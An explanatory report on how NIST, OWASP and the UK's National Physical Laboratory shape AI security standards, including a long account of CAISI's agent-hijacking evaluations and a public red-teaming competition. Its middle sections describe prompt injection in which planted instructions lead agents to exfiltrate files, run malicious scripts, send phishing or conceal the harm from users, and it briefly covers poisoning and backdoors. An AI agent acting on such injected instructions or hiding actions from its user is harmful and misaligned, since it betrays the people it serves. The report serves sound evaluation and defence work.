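# How NIST, OWASP and the National Physical Laboratory Shape AI Security Measurement and Mitigation Standards

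## What AI security standards are, and who writes them

AI security is the protection of an AI system, its data and its users against deliberate attack. Its standards are either documents that set out how to build and run such systems securely or shared test methods that let different laboratories compare how well the protection works. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopt the documents under fixed rules of consultation and voting, and three European bodies do the same for Europe. Some of the most used guidance, however, comes from organisations that issue it without such a procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that relies on volunteers, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) looks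 after measurement for the United Kingdom. Such bodies can loosely be called "standards-adjacent" because their guidance or measurement methods feed into formal standards or are used in their place.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that agencies were mostly complying but still had both terms on their websites. This report uses "AI".

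### Two meanings of "standard"

ISO 216 is a documentary standard that sets the sizes of office paper, including 210 by 297 millimetres for A4. Paper makers and printer makers both follow it, so any A4 sheet fits any A4 tray. The weight that an inspector uses to check a shop's scales is a measurement standard. Its value comes from comparison with a more accurate weight rather than from a vote. That weight was in turn compared with a better one, and so on back to a national laboratory.

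NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) makes the same distinction. It uses "standard" alone for a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use, as distinct from measurement standards, reference materials and reference data. Writers on AI safety often use the word less carefully. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes general agreement that standards matter for the most advanced models, but much less clarity about what the word means.

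A measurement standard for AI security is a reference method or test that lets different laboratories compare their results. One common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker reaches the goal. If two laboratories both report 20% for the same system but tried different attacks on different tasks, the matching figures mean very little. Auditors also need an agreed way to measure resistance to an attack, because without one they can hardly check whether a system meets a requirement to resist it. Formal standards bodies had done little about this by mid-2024. NIST counted the projects of the main ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI and found that only 3 of 28 published projects, and 4 of 33 in progress, concerned measurement.

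### The attacks

In a *data poisoning* attack, the attacker adds false or altered examples to a model's training data, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a flaw that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A buyer who tests a backdoored model on ordinary inputs may see nothing wrong with it.

*Adversarial inputs*, which many documents list as evasion attacks, change what goes into a model but not the model itself. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mislabel it.

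*Model theft* means copying a model's files, or rebuilding the model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers. Some attacks use similar access to extract information about the training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the data, and model inversion reconstructs parts of it.

*Prompt injection* places instructions in what a language model reads to make it depart from its user's or operator's wishes. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably separate them. An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as email, files or a web browser. *Agent hijacking* is prompt injection through outside data that makes an agent take harmful actions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email when one message contains an instruction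 to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. The attacker only has to send that message, and needs no password or direct access to the agent.

The danger of any of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows and can access, which security researchers describe in a threat model. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues' *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review that Queen's University Belfast carried out for the UK government, describes the two extremes. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs.

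Attacks made with AI are a separate matter from attacks on AI. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, better protection against poisoning or injection would not help the people who receive them. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, separates the security of AI from both its malicious use and its use in defence, and most standards work does the same. The distinction is a little less clear in testing, where one laboratory may examine both how easily attackers can compromise a model and how much the model would help them.

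### From proposal to published standard

An international standard on any of these attacks has to pass through a committee, which for AI is usually part of ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee 1. Its subcommittee 42 covers AI in general, and its subcommittee 27 covers information security. The members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and DIN for Germany, and each country has one vote. Active members are called P-members (for "participating"), and observers are called O-members.

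The rules changed recently. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, announced one common rulebook from 5 October 2026, in place of separate supplements for ISO, IEC and the joint committee. In that edition ISO/IEC (2026) lay down these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members of the committee | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of the votes, and experts from at least four or five P-members, depending on the committee's size |
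| Working draft | Experts in a working group | No fixed period | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | P-members comment, the chair judges | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus among P-members |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |
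| Publication | The central offices of ISO and IEC | Up to 6 weeks | Correction of errors only |

The people who write an ISO working draft sit as independent experts, not as national delegates, according to ISO's guide to voting. National positions come in later, mainly with the enquiry draft, which each national body circulates at home before it votes. Abstentions and votes against that give no technical reason are not counted in the ballots on the enquiry and final drafts. The chair may skip the committee draft if the experts already agree, and an enquiry draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication.

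With one committee draft, the default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. The committee spends the rest of the time drafting, meeting and answering comments, every one of which requires a response. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, though the committee may obtain one extension of up to a year. Under the earlier rules, the default path took up to 36 months and the shortest about nine, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, standard.no.

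ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on security threats to AI systems, took longer, roughly four years. The consultancy IsecT's guide *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) dates the start of work to 2022. In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues still listed the document at the preparatory stage. The project's ISO/IEC record shows that comments on a committee draft closed on 21 March 2024. The German public had until 9 July 2025 to comment on the enquiry draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). The final draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), followed in June 2026, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026.

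This project may not be typical, but it is the closest to this subject. Those four years were an awkward time for it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and users of language models and agents worry most about different attacks from those that worried users of image classifiers. The committee kept up to a degree. IsecT counts at least a dozen threats in the published text, including prompt injection, with about a page on each covering the threat, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. That is enough to tell an organisation what it should be thinking about, but rather little for an engineer who has to choose between defences.

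Europe's own standards bodies are CEN, which covers most fields, CENELEC, which covers electrical ones, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC can adopt texts from ISO and IEC under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements, and Bezombes and colleagues describe two joint committees that do so, one for cybersecurity and one for AI. Where no suitable international text exists, the European bodies write their own, such as CEN's draft *prEN 18282* on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. National votes are also part of the European process. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reported that ETSI's AI security standard of January 2026 went through one.

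The European route differs in its link to the law. The European Commission can request a standard to support a particular law. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An ISO standard does not have that effect by itself.

### What the procedure buys, and what it costs

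The ISO/IEC rules define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required, so a company or country that objects to a clause has a right to be heard and may appeal, but cannot veto it. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection is serious enough to count as sustained opposition. National bodies may then adopt the text as a national standard. This lets a regulator in a participating country cite a document that the country's experts had the chance to amend and its standards body had the chance to reject, which is not true of guidance that a foreign agency or a group of volunteers publishes online.

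The claim to represent everybody has limits, though. ISO/IEC lists experts' travel and working time among the costs, and national bodies and the experts' employers have to pay for much of that. One vote per country does not mean that every country, let alone every small company, had somebody in the room when the experts wrote the draft. DIN also charged readers at least 233.60 euros for the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090, whereas NIST and OWASP give their documents away.

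Delay is the other problem, and for AI probably the larger one. NIST's 2024 plan says that a standard written before the science is ready may be ill-founded or even harmful, and that one published after the technology has moved on is useless. It warns that existing procedures "may well struggle to keep up" with AI. As a partial remedy, the plan proposes publishing guidelines and technical reports first, although these have looser requirements and less consensus behind them. It lists security and privacy among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation, though some of their subtopics needed more study. It places datasets for testing and evaluation in a lower group because they needed more scientific work.

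The formal system also has quicker types of document. For a subject still under development, a committee can issue a Technical Specification after one eight-week ballot, with a two-thirds majority of its P-members. For an urgent market need, it can issue a Publicly Available Specification, and can do so by adopting a document that an outside organisation has already published. Outside organisations can also take part through a formal liaison, which lets them see drafts and contribute text but not vote. Category A, the closest kind of liaison, lets an organisation propose new work. When laboratories test a method against one another during a project, that time does not count towards the overall development time.

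How quickly a standard gets written depends a good deal on whether someone brings the committee a usable draft and whether the experts already agree on what it should contain. The contrast between slow formal bodies and quick informal ones is therefore easy to exaggerate.

### NIST, OWASP and the National Physical Laboratory

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, and Congress provides most of its funding. NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* describes the agency's mission as "advancing measurement science, standards, and technology". Two parts of NIST matter most for AI security. The Information Technology Laboratory writes guidance and works on test methods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, evaluates American and foreign models and develops practices for securing them. Companies give CAISI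 access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

NIST's AI guidance is also voluntary for private companies, and the slides distinguish such guidelines from standards. NIST is one of many contributors to the international committees, and its list of projects includes ISO/IEC 27090. It has recently begun writing "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies to develop.

OWASP started in 2001 as a community of people who secure web software. A US non-profit foundation runs it, funded by memberships, sponsors and conferences, and volunteers write most of its documents. OWASP has no legal mandate and cannot compel anyone to follow its guidance. Its authority depends on security teams, toolmakers and auditors accepting it, and in web security it has long had a great deal. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found three OWASP publications on AI by the end of 2023: a guide to security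 and privacy, and separate lists of the top ten threats to machine learning and to large language models. This way of working is quick and open to almost anyone, but each document depends on who has time to spare, and sponsors may well sell products in the field it covers.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the UK's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. The government owns the company that runs it and funds much of its work through the national measurement programme. The rest of its income comes from calibration and research for paying customers. British manufacturers can trace their instruments back to references that NPL maintains, and laboratories abroad accept the results because national institutes regularly compare their references. NPL's authority is only technical, so AI developers are free to ignore any test it proposes.

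The label "standards-adjacent" fits these organisations unevenly, and works only for the role of supplying text or methods for AI security without running the vote that turns them into a formal standard. It suits OWASP well. It suits NIST less well, because NIST issues Federal Information Processing Standards, including the AES encryption standard, which bind US federal agencies except in national security systems. NIST is also the US counterpart to NPL and maintains the country's physical measurement standards. NPL works alongside the committees that write standards documents but is central to measurement, so whether it is "adjacent" depends on which kind of standard is meant. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues had the same difficulty when they sorted their sources, and put NIST with ISO and ETSI among the standards development organisations and OWASP among the non-profits.

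### The starting point in 2024

*Towards Secure AI* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), judged international standards for AI security to be nascent. It said that many of the problems were familiar and that committees could solve them by updating existing cybersecurity standards. The new and fast-moving problems lay in generative AI and in AI supply chains, meaning the data, models and software that developers take from others. CETaS called for governments to give standards bodies more support and to make the important standards accessible to the people who must apply them. It also called for more research, so that future standards would offer "robust and specific mitigation strategies" as well as identifying vulnerabilities. A later event notice, AI Standards Hub's *Towards secure AI for all* (2024), described AI security as an urgent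 problem that needed agile intervention, with standards as one tool among several.

Bezombes and colleagues had reached a similar view a year earlier. They argued that general standards for information security and quality management could reduce some of the risks, if they came with guidance on applying them to AI. But existing standards seemed to lack metrics for robustness and ways to trace data and AI components, and parts of the subject still needed more research before they could be fully standardised.

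Asking for specific mitigations assumes that someone knows which ones work, and the Belfast review gives reason to doubt this. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues searched about 18,000 publications from 2013 to the end of 2023 and analysed 415 closely: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards organisations, 31 industrial reports and 20 government documents. The academic work relied on laboratory experiments with public datasets, mostly in image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate. About 60% of the papers on attacks assumed a white-box attacker, and a quarter assumed one who could easily interfere with training. For defences, the reviewers reported "No evaluation in the wild", though a handful of studies used realistic testbeds or simulators.

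The strongest and most common defence was adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data so that the model learns to withstand them. Nobody can prove that it will withstand attacks it wasn't tested against. Certifiable defences come with a mathematical proof, but they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and took several orders of magnitude longer to train, even on small models. The reviewers found no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions, and predicted that most would underperform once AI products reached millions of users.

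Guidance from industry, governments and standards bodies covered the deployment and monitoring that academics mostly overlooked, but it rested largely on expert opinion and existing literature, without measurements of its own. The measurements available to a committee choosing a defence to recommend therefore came from papers that tested defences under unrealistic conditions.

Some of the criticism needs qualifying. White-box tests show the worst an attacker could do, as the reviewers acknowledge, and white-box attacks are realistic when a developer publishes a model's weights. The review covered only public, English-language sources and favoured leading venues, so it may have missed what companies knew privately. Its cut-off also limits it, because academic papers from before 2024 concern classifiers far more than language models. The reviewers could cite very few published attacks on systems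 in actual use, one of them on ChatGPT, and there was almost nothing to review on agents that read other people's text and then act on it.

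## How NIST measures whether AI agents can be hijacked

NIST published its first experiments on such agents on 17 January 2025. They came from CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that CAISI changed its name after the September 2026 order on terminology. Its published hijacking tests predate the change and carry the old name.

### The test, step by step

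For the experiments in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich. A single test runs as follows:

1. The evaluator sets up a simulated workplace. AgentDojo has four, for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, each with simulated tools for the agent to use.
2. The agent receives an ordinary job, for example to list tomorrow's meetings.
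3. On the way it reads something in which the evaluator has planted an instruction, such as the notes to a calendar entry. The instruction asks for a second job that the user never wanted, such as sending a file to a stranger.
4. The agent works until it stops.
5. The evaluator checks whether the agent carried out the second job. If it did, the attack succeeded.

In CAISI's terms, a hijacking scenario combines the job the user gives the agent (the user task) with the job an attacker plants (the injection task). An "attack" is a way of wording and presenting the planted instruction, so an evaluator can reuse one attack with many injection tasks.

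An attack counts as successful only if the agent acts on it. An agent that warns its user about the strange calendar entry and does nothing else has resisted the attack, while one that sends the file has been hijacked, even if it then gives the user a perfect list of meetings. The attack success rate does not measure whether the agent is useful, since an agent that refused to open the calendar would never be hijacked by anything in it. A sensible evaluator therefore also counts completed user tasks.

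### The experiments of January 2025

CAISI tested agents that ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. AgentDojo's results had placed it among the models that best resisted hijacking. Few people would choose that model today, and its scores are out of date, but the experiments are still useful because they show what caused the scores to change.

The staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding injection tasks for three kinds of serious harm that it had not covered. In one task, the agent had to download and run a program from an untrusted address, which would let an attacker run any code on the user's computer. In others, it had to send user data in bulk, such as every file in the user's cloud storage, to an unknown recipient. In a phishing task, it had to write a personalised email to everyone the user was due to meet, with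 a link that an attacker could control. The agent frequently complied with all three kinds of task. CAISI published the extended suite for others to use.

A red team is a group that attacks a system with permission, to find its weaknesses. CAISI formed one with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to develop attacks specifically for this model. The team developed its attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that attacks that fit only the practice tasks would not score well. On the unseen tasks, the strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

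Both measurements used the same model, and only the work put into the attack differed. A company that knew only the 11% figure might have let such an agent read its incoming mail, perhaps with some monitoring, and would have badly underestimated the risk. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three workplaces, which they weren't designed for, so a real attacker may not need to know much about a victim's setup. The test covered one model in a simulation and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice, but the gap between the two results is too wide to put down to chance.

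CAISI also compared success rates across five injection tasks: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, passing on a login code, sending personalised phishing emails to the day's contacts, and extorting the user by copying their largest files to the attacker, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. Running the script was both likely to succeed and very harmful. Stealing large amounts of data seldom succeeded, though CAISI warned against dismissing it for that reason. The average is a poor guide to risk because it gives a harmless email the same weight as extortion, and publishing it alone leaves out the more useful results for each task.

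### What 25 tries reveal

Most test suites, including AgentDojo, try each attack once. But a language model's output varies from run to run, and attackers will retry if doing so is free. CAISI therefore repeated the attack 25 times on each of the five tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The rise from 57% to 80% after 25 attempts is much smaller than it would be if every attempt at every task had the same independent 57% chance of success. In that case, the chance of all 25 attempts failing would be 0.43 to the power of 25, or less than one in a billion, and the success rate would be practically 100%. The chances therefore can't have been equal, and in some scenarios the attack must have failed almost every time. An attack with a 2.7% chance of success on each try has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries.

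Both figures would fit if, for example, the attack had a 71% chance of working per try on four tasks and never worked on a fifth. The average success rate would then be 57% for one try and 80% for 25. The real results were surely messier, and some of the difference may come from the user tasks paired with each injection task. Whatever the pattern, repeating an attack on a task helps only if it has some chance of working there.

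Testing each task more than once matters most when the attack success rate is low. Suppose two agents are each tested once on 100 tasks, and attacks succeed on two tasks for both. If the first agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked on each try at any task, an attacker with 25 tries at a task will succeed at least once about 40% of the time. If the second is always hijacked on the same two tasks and never on the other 98, its rate stays at 2% however many times the attacker tries, and its developer can examine those two tasks.

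### The public competition with Gray Swan

A small red team will miss attacks that a crowd would find. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which the public attacked 13 leading models for $40,000 in prizes. UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored the competition, and CAISI contributed to the analysis method and received the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include UK AISI and CAISI staff, reports the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a shorter account.

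The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. In each scenario, the participant controlled one fixed part of what the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The harmful action was close to the agent's normal work. For example, the participant might try to make an agent that was sorting email mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read, so that the user missed it.

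Most scenarios also required the agent to conceal the harm by giving the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. A program checked the agent's actions, and a second judge scored the final answer. This definition of success is stricter than the one CAISI used in 2025. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program detected the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% counted as full successes. Requiring concealment is realistic because few users read an agent's logs, but it excludes about half of that model's harmful actions from the headline success rate.

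After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Gemini. With only 13 models, the weak overall link between ability and resistance could easily be due to chance.

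These percentages can't be compared with the 81% of January 2025, which was CAISI's figure for the best attack its red team found. The competition's rate is an average over everything the participants tried, including unfinished drafts. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, and a successful attempt that nobody submitted counted as a failure. Across all models, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submitted attempts. Even a low rate can matter, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to about 60 successes, which covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

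Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. This reasoning is fair about attackers' knowledge but less convincing about their skill, since a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and a determined professional may do much better than the average entrant.

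One reason to doubt the ranking is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had staff among the authors and models in the contest. However, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, which makes favouritism by the attackers unlikely. Most models attracted a similar number of attackers, and their order stayed largely stable during the competition. A bigger concern is that the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning on most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a later check on Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Buyers who run these models with reasoning on might see a different order.

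#### Attacks that transfer

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on resistant ones, and none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also found a single template that, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

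Their explanation is that attacks that overcome strong training exploit something basic in how language models follow instructions. This is plausible, and the common template supports it. But there were only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for another, which would make attacks seem to transfer between models more than they do. Either way, the risk for a buyer is that an attacker who wants to hijack an agent built on a weaker model can practise on a stronger one, without access to the target.

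Transfer also makes publishing a test a problem. Dziemian and colleagues released the scenarios and the software but held back most of the attacks. The 95 they published had all worked on Qwen but on none of the models with private weights. They gave the full set to CAISI and UK AISI, and gave each company the attacks on its own models.

### CAISI's newer tests

According to a slide presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI has built its own test from scratch, a simulated office modelled on Google's Workspace, and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built an automated red team, a program that evolves attacks by trying a set of candidates, keeping and varying the ones that work best, and trying again. The program can run for as long as the evaluator likes, so CAISI can measure how much searching it takes to find a successful attack, as well as whether the program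 finds one.

Both parts appear in CAISI's newest hijacking test, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with published weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI first tested 31 attacks already on the internet, using four injection tasks and hiding the instruction in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, it chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

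The results were less reassuring with the automated red team, which designs its attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than the American models whose weights are private. CAISI concluded that the model was "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. It was right to be cautious, because the adaptive part of the test covered only one injection task and one hiding place, with five runs of the search.

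CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and the American models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protection that Z.ai might add to its commercial service, and tested the American models through their developers' services with safeguards switched on. This is a reasonable way to compare what users would get by downloading GLM-5.2 or renting access to the American models, but some of the American models' advantage may come from the safeguards rather than the models themselves.

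An earlier CAISI evaluation, in 2025, found larger differences. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI recalled in its summary that attackers could more easily trick the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over login details. The different results for two Chinese developers suggest that a model's country is not a good measure of its security.

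CAISI does some of its security work on real products. OpenAI has described how CAISI and UK AISI test its products end to end. CyberScoop reported that the work with NIST found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker bypass OpenAI's protections and remotely control computer systems the agent was using. A test in a simulated office would probably have missed them, because it examines the model's behaviour and not the product around it.

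A later joint test, reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), examined attacks made with AI rather than hijacking. Its measures included how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and UK AISI summarized the model's performance as behind that of the leading American models.

### NIST AI 800-2: how to run an automated benchmark

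The results of all these tests depend on the choice of tasks, attacks, number of tries and settings. NIST has begun to write guidance on how to make and report these choices. CAISI announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and score, for both language models and agents. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, working for a developer, a customer or an independent tester.

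The draft has three parts. The first covers the purpose of an evaluation and the choice of suitable benchmarks, the second covers setting up and running the tests, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results. A bank testing whether its payments agent can be hijacked might realise from the first part that a test on travel bookings is weak evidence about that agent. Under the second, it would decide in advance which tools the agent has and how many attempts to run. Under the third, it would publish those details with the score so that others could repeat the test.

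An evaluator who chooses benchmarks after seeing the scores can make almost any model look good. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. The model was competitive with leading American models in DeepSeek's own report, but it did worse on some CAISI tests that the report did not include. Those tests measured ability, not security, but a company that wants a low attack success rate has the same temptation to choose benchmarks after seeing the scores.

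Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. It apparently remains a draft, since NIST's list of AI news contained no notice of a final version on 5 December 2026. The centre's newest draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about a different subject, uplift, which means how much an AI system improves what people can do. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

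For hijacking, the main weakness of AI 800-2 is its scope. According to the draft's introduction, quoted in a comment from Princeton University, the document focuses on measuring models' capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to make reliability an aim of evaluation in its own right, since accuracy alone is not enough. They have a point, as the 25 tries illustrate. An agent that resists an attack nine times and obeys it the tenth leaves its owner with a serious problem despite its good average.

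### NIST AI 800-3: how much a score can tell

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), which CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory published in February 2026, distinguishes two things that a single score can mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the questions in a benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions from which the benchmark is a sample. NIST writes about correct answers, but the same reasoning works for successful attacks.

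If an attack always works on 50 of a benchmark's 100 hijacking tasks and never works on the other 50, its success rate on the benchmark will be exactly 50% however often the evaluator runs the test. This leaves no uncertainty about how well the attack works on those 100 tasks.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know the rate for all office tasks of this kind. Another sample of 100 might have contained 44 vulnerable tasks, or 57. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value because of which tasks happened to be sampled. The usual formula is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Half the results here are 1 and half are 0, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly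 40% to 60%. Narrowing it requires more tasks rather than more tries at the same ones, and halving the error requires a total of 400 tasks.

Compare a second benchmark on which every task has a 50% chance of a successful attack on each try. A single run of either benchmark would give a score of about 50%, with nothing to tell them apart. With 25 tries at each task, they look quite different:

| | Attack always works on half the tasks, never on the rest | Attack has a 50% chance on every task |
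|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per try | 50% | About 50% |
| Tasks with at least one success in 25 tries | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Standard error for these 100 tasks | 0 | 1 point |
| Standard error for all such tasks | 5 points | 1 point |

Evaluators often report one average and one formula for its error without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which covers questions of that kind in general. NIST found that the usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The first column shows an extreme case, where the formula gives an error of 5 points and the correct error for the fixed benchmark is zero. The distinction can change the conclusion of a comparison, because two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions when there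 is too little evidence to say that they differ on such questions in general.

NIST also demonstrates a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each system has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a correct answer follows from the difference between them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The model treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve, and fitting it to all the results estimates the abilities and the spread of the difficulties together. For hijacking, *a* would stand for the strength of the attack against a given agent and *d* for how hard the task is to hijack. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities (the abilities) with random ones (the difficulties).

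The method gives a more precise estimate from the same data, along with information about the questions themselves. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three common benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two sets of reasoning problems. In the set about simple tables, each question tended to get the same result every time, but some questions were much harder than others. In the set about whether arguments are logically valid, the questions were more similar in difficulty, and the answers to each varied more. The 83% average doesn't show this difference, which is a milder form of the contrast in the table above.

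The method requires extra assumptions. NIST says that it gives good estimates when the model fits the data, and that it offers some ways to check the fit. Security data may fit worse than exam questions do. In the equation above, no finite difficulty makes success certain or impossible, so the model would be a poor fit for tasks on which an attack always or never works. NIST's examples did not include a hijacking benchmark, so it remains to be seen how well the method works on one.

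The distinction is useful for reading published results even without the mixed model. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is this narrow because it treats tens of thousands of attempts as independent. It is fine as a description of that competition, but far too narrow for tool-using agents in general, because the attempts came from a few hundred people and concerned 18 tool-use scenarios.

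### Fixed tests and changing attacks

With enough tasks, CAISI could have made the standard error on its 11% attack success rate from January 2025 as small as it wanted, but the figure would still have been 70 percentage points below the result of the best new attack. Standard errors measure uncertainty from sampling and don't account for an attacker who searches for an attack that works rather than picking one at random from a list.

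The main argument against fixed security benchmarks is that their scores improve faster than security does, and the evidence for it is strong. Attacks become less effective once developers know about them, while new attacks appear that the benchmark lacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. GLM-5.2 is a recent example, since a test using only public attacks would have given it a perfect score.

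NIST accepts the criticism, stating in a March 2026 presentation that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist adaptive attackers. Since January 2025, CAISI has said that evaluators should keep extending their tests and develop new attacks for each new system. The competition's organisers likewise planned to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and models, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, they held further rounds through August 2026. Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest, partly funded by Reflection, to attack agents as companies deploy them.

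Changing the scenarios and attacks makes sense for security, but it makes results harder to compare over time. If they change every quarter, a fall in the attack success rate from 5% to 3% may mean that the models improved or that the new scenarios were harder to attack. The score also depends partly on who ran the test, because a good red team will find more vulnerabilities than a poor one.

CAISI's automated red team partly addresses this problem. The evaluator keeps the search method and its budget constant, lets the attacks vary, and plots the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of candidate attacks. Two models that face the same search can then be compared fairly. Safes are rated in a similar way, by how long they withstand a skilled person with certain tools. The search program will become outdated, and some models may be weak against attacks it never generates.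 It still seems a better basis for comparison than a fixed list of attacks, at least if evaluators retest older models whenever they improve the program.

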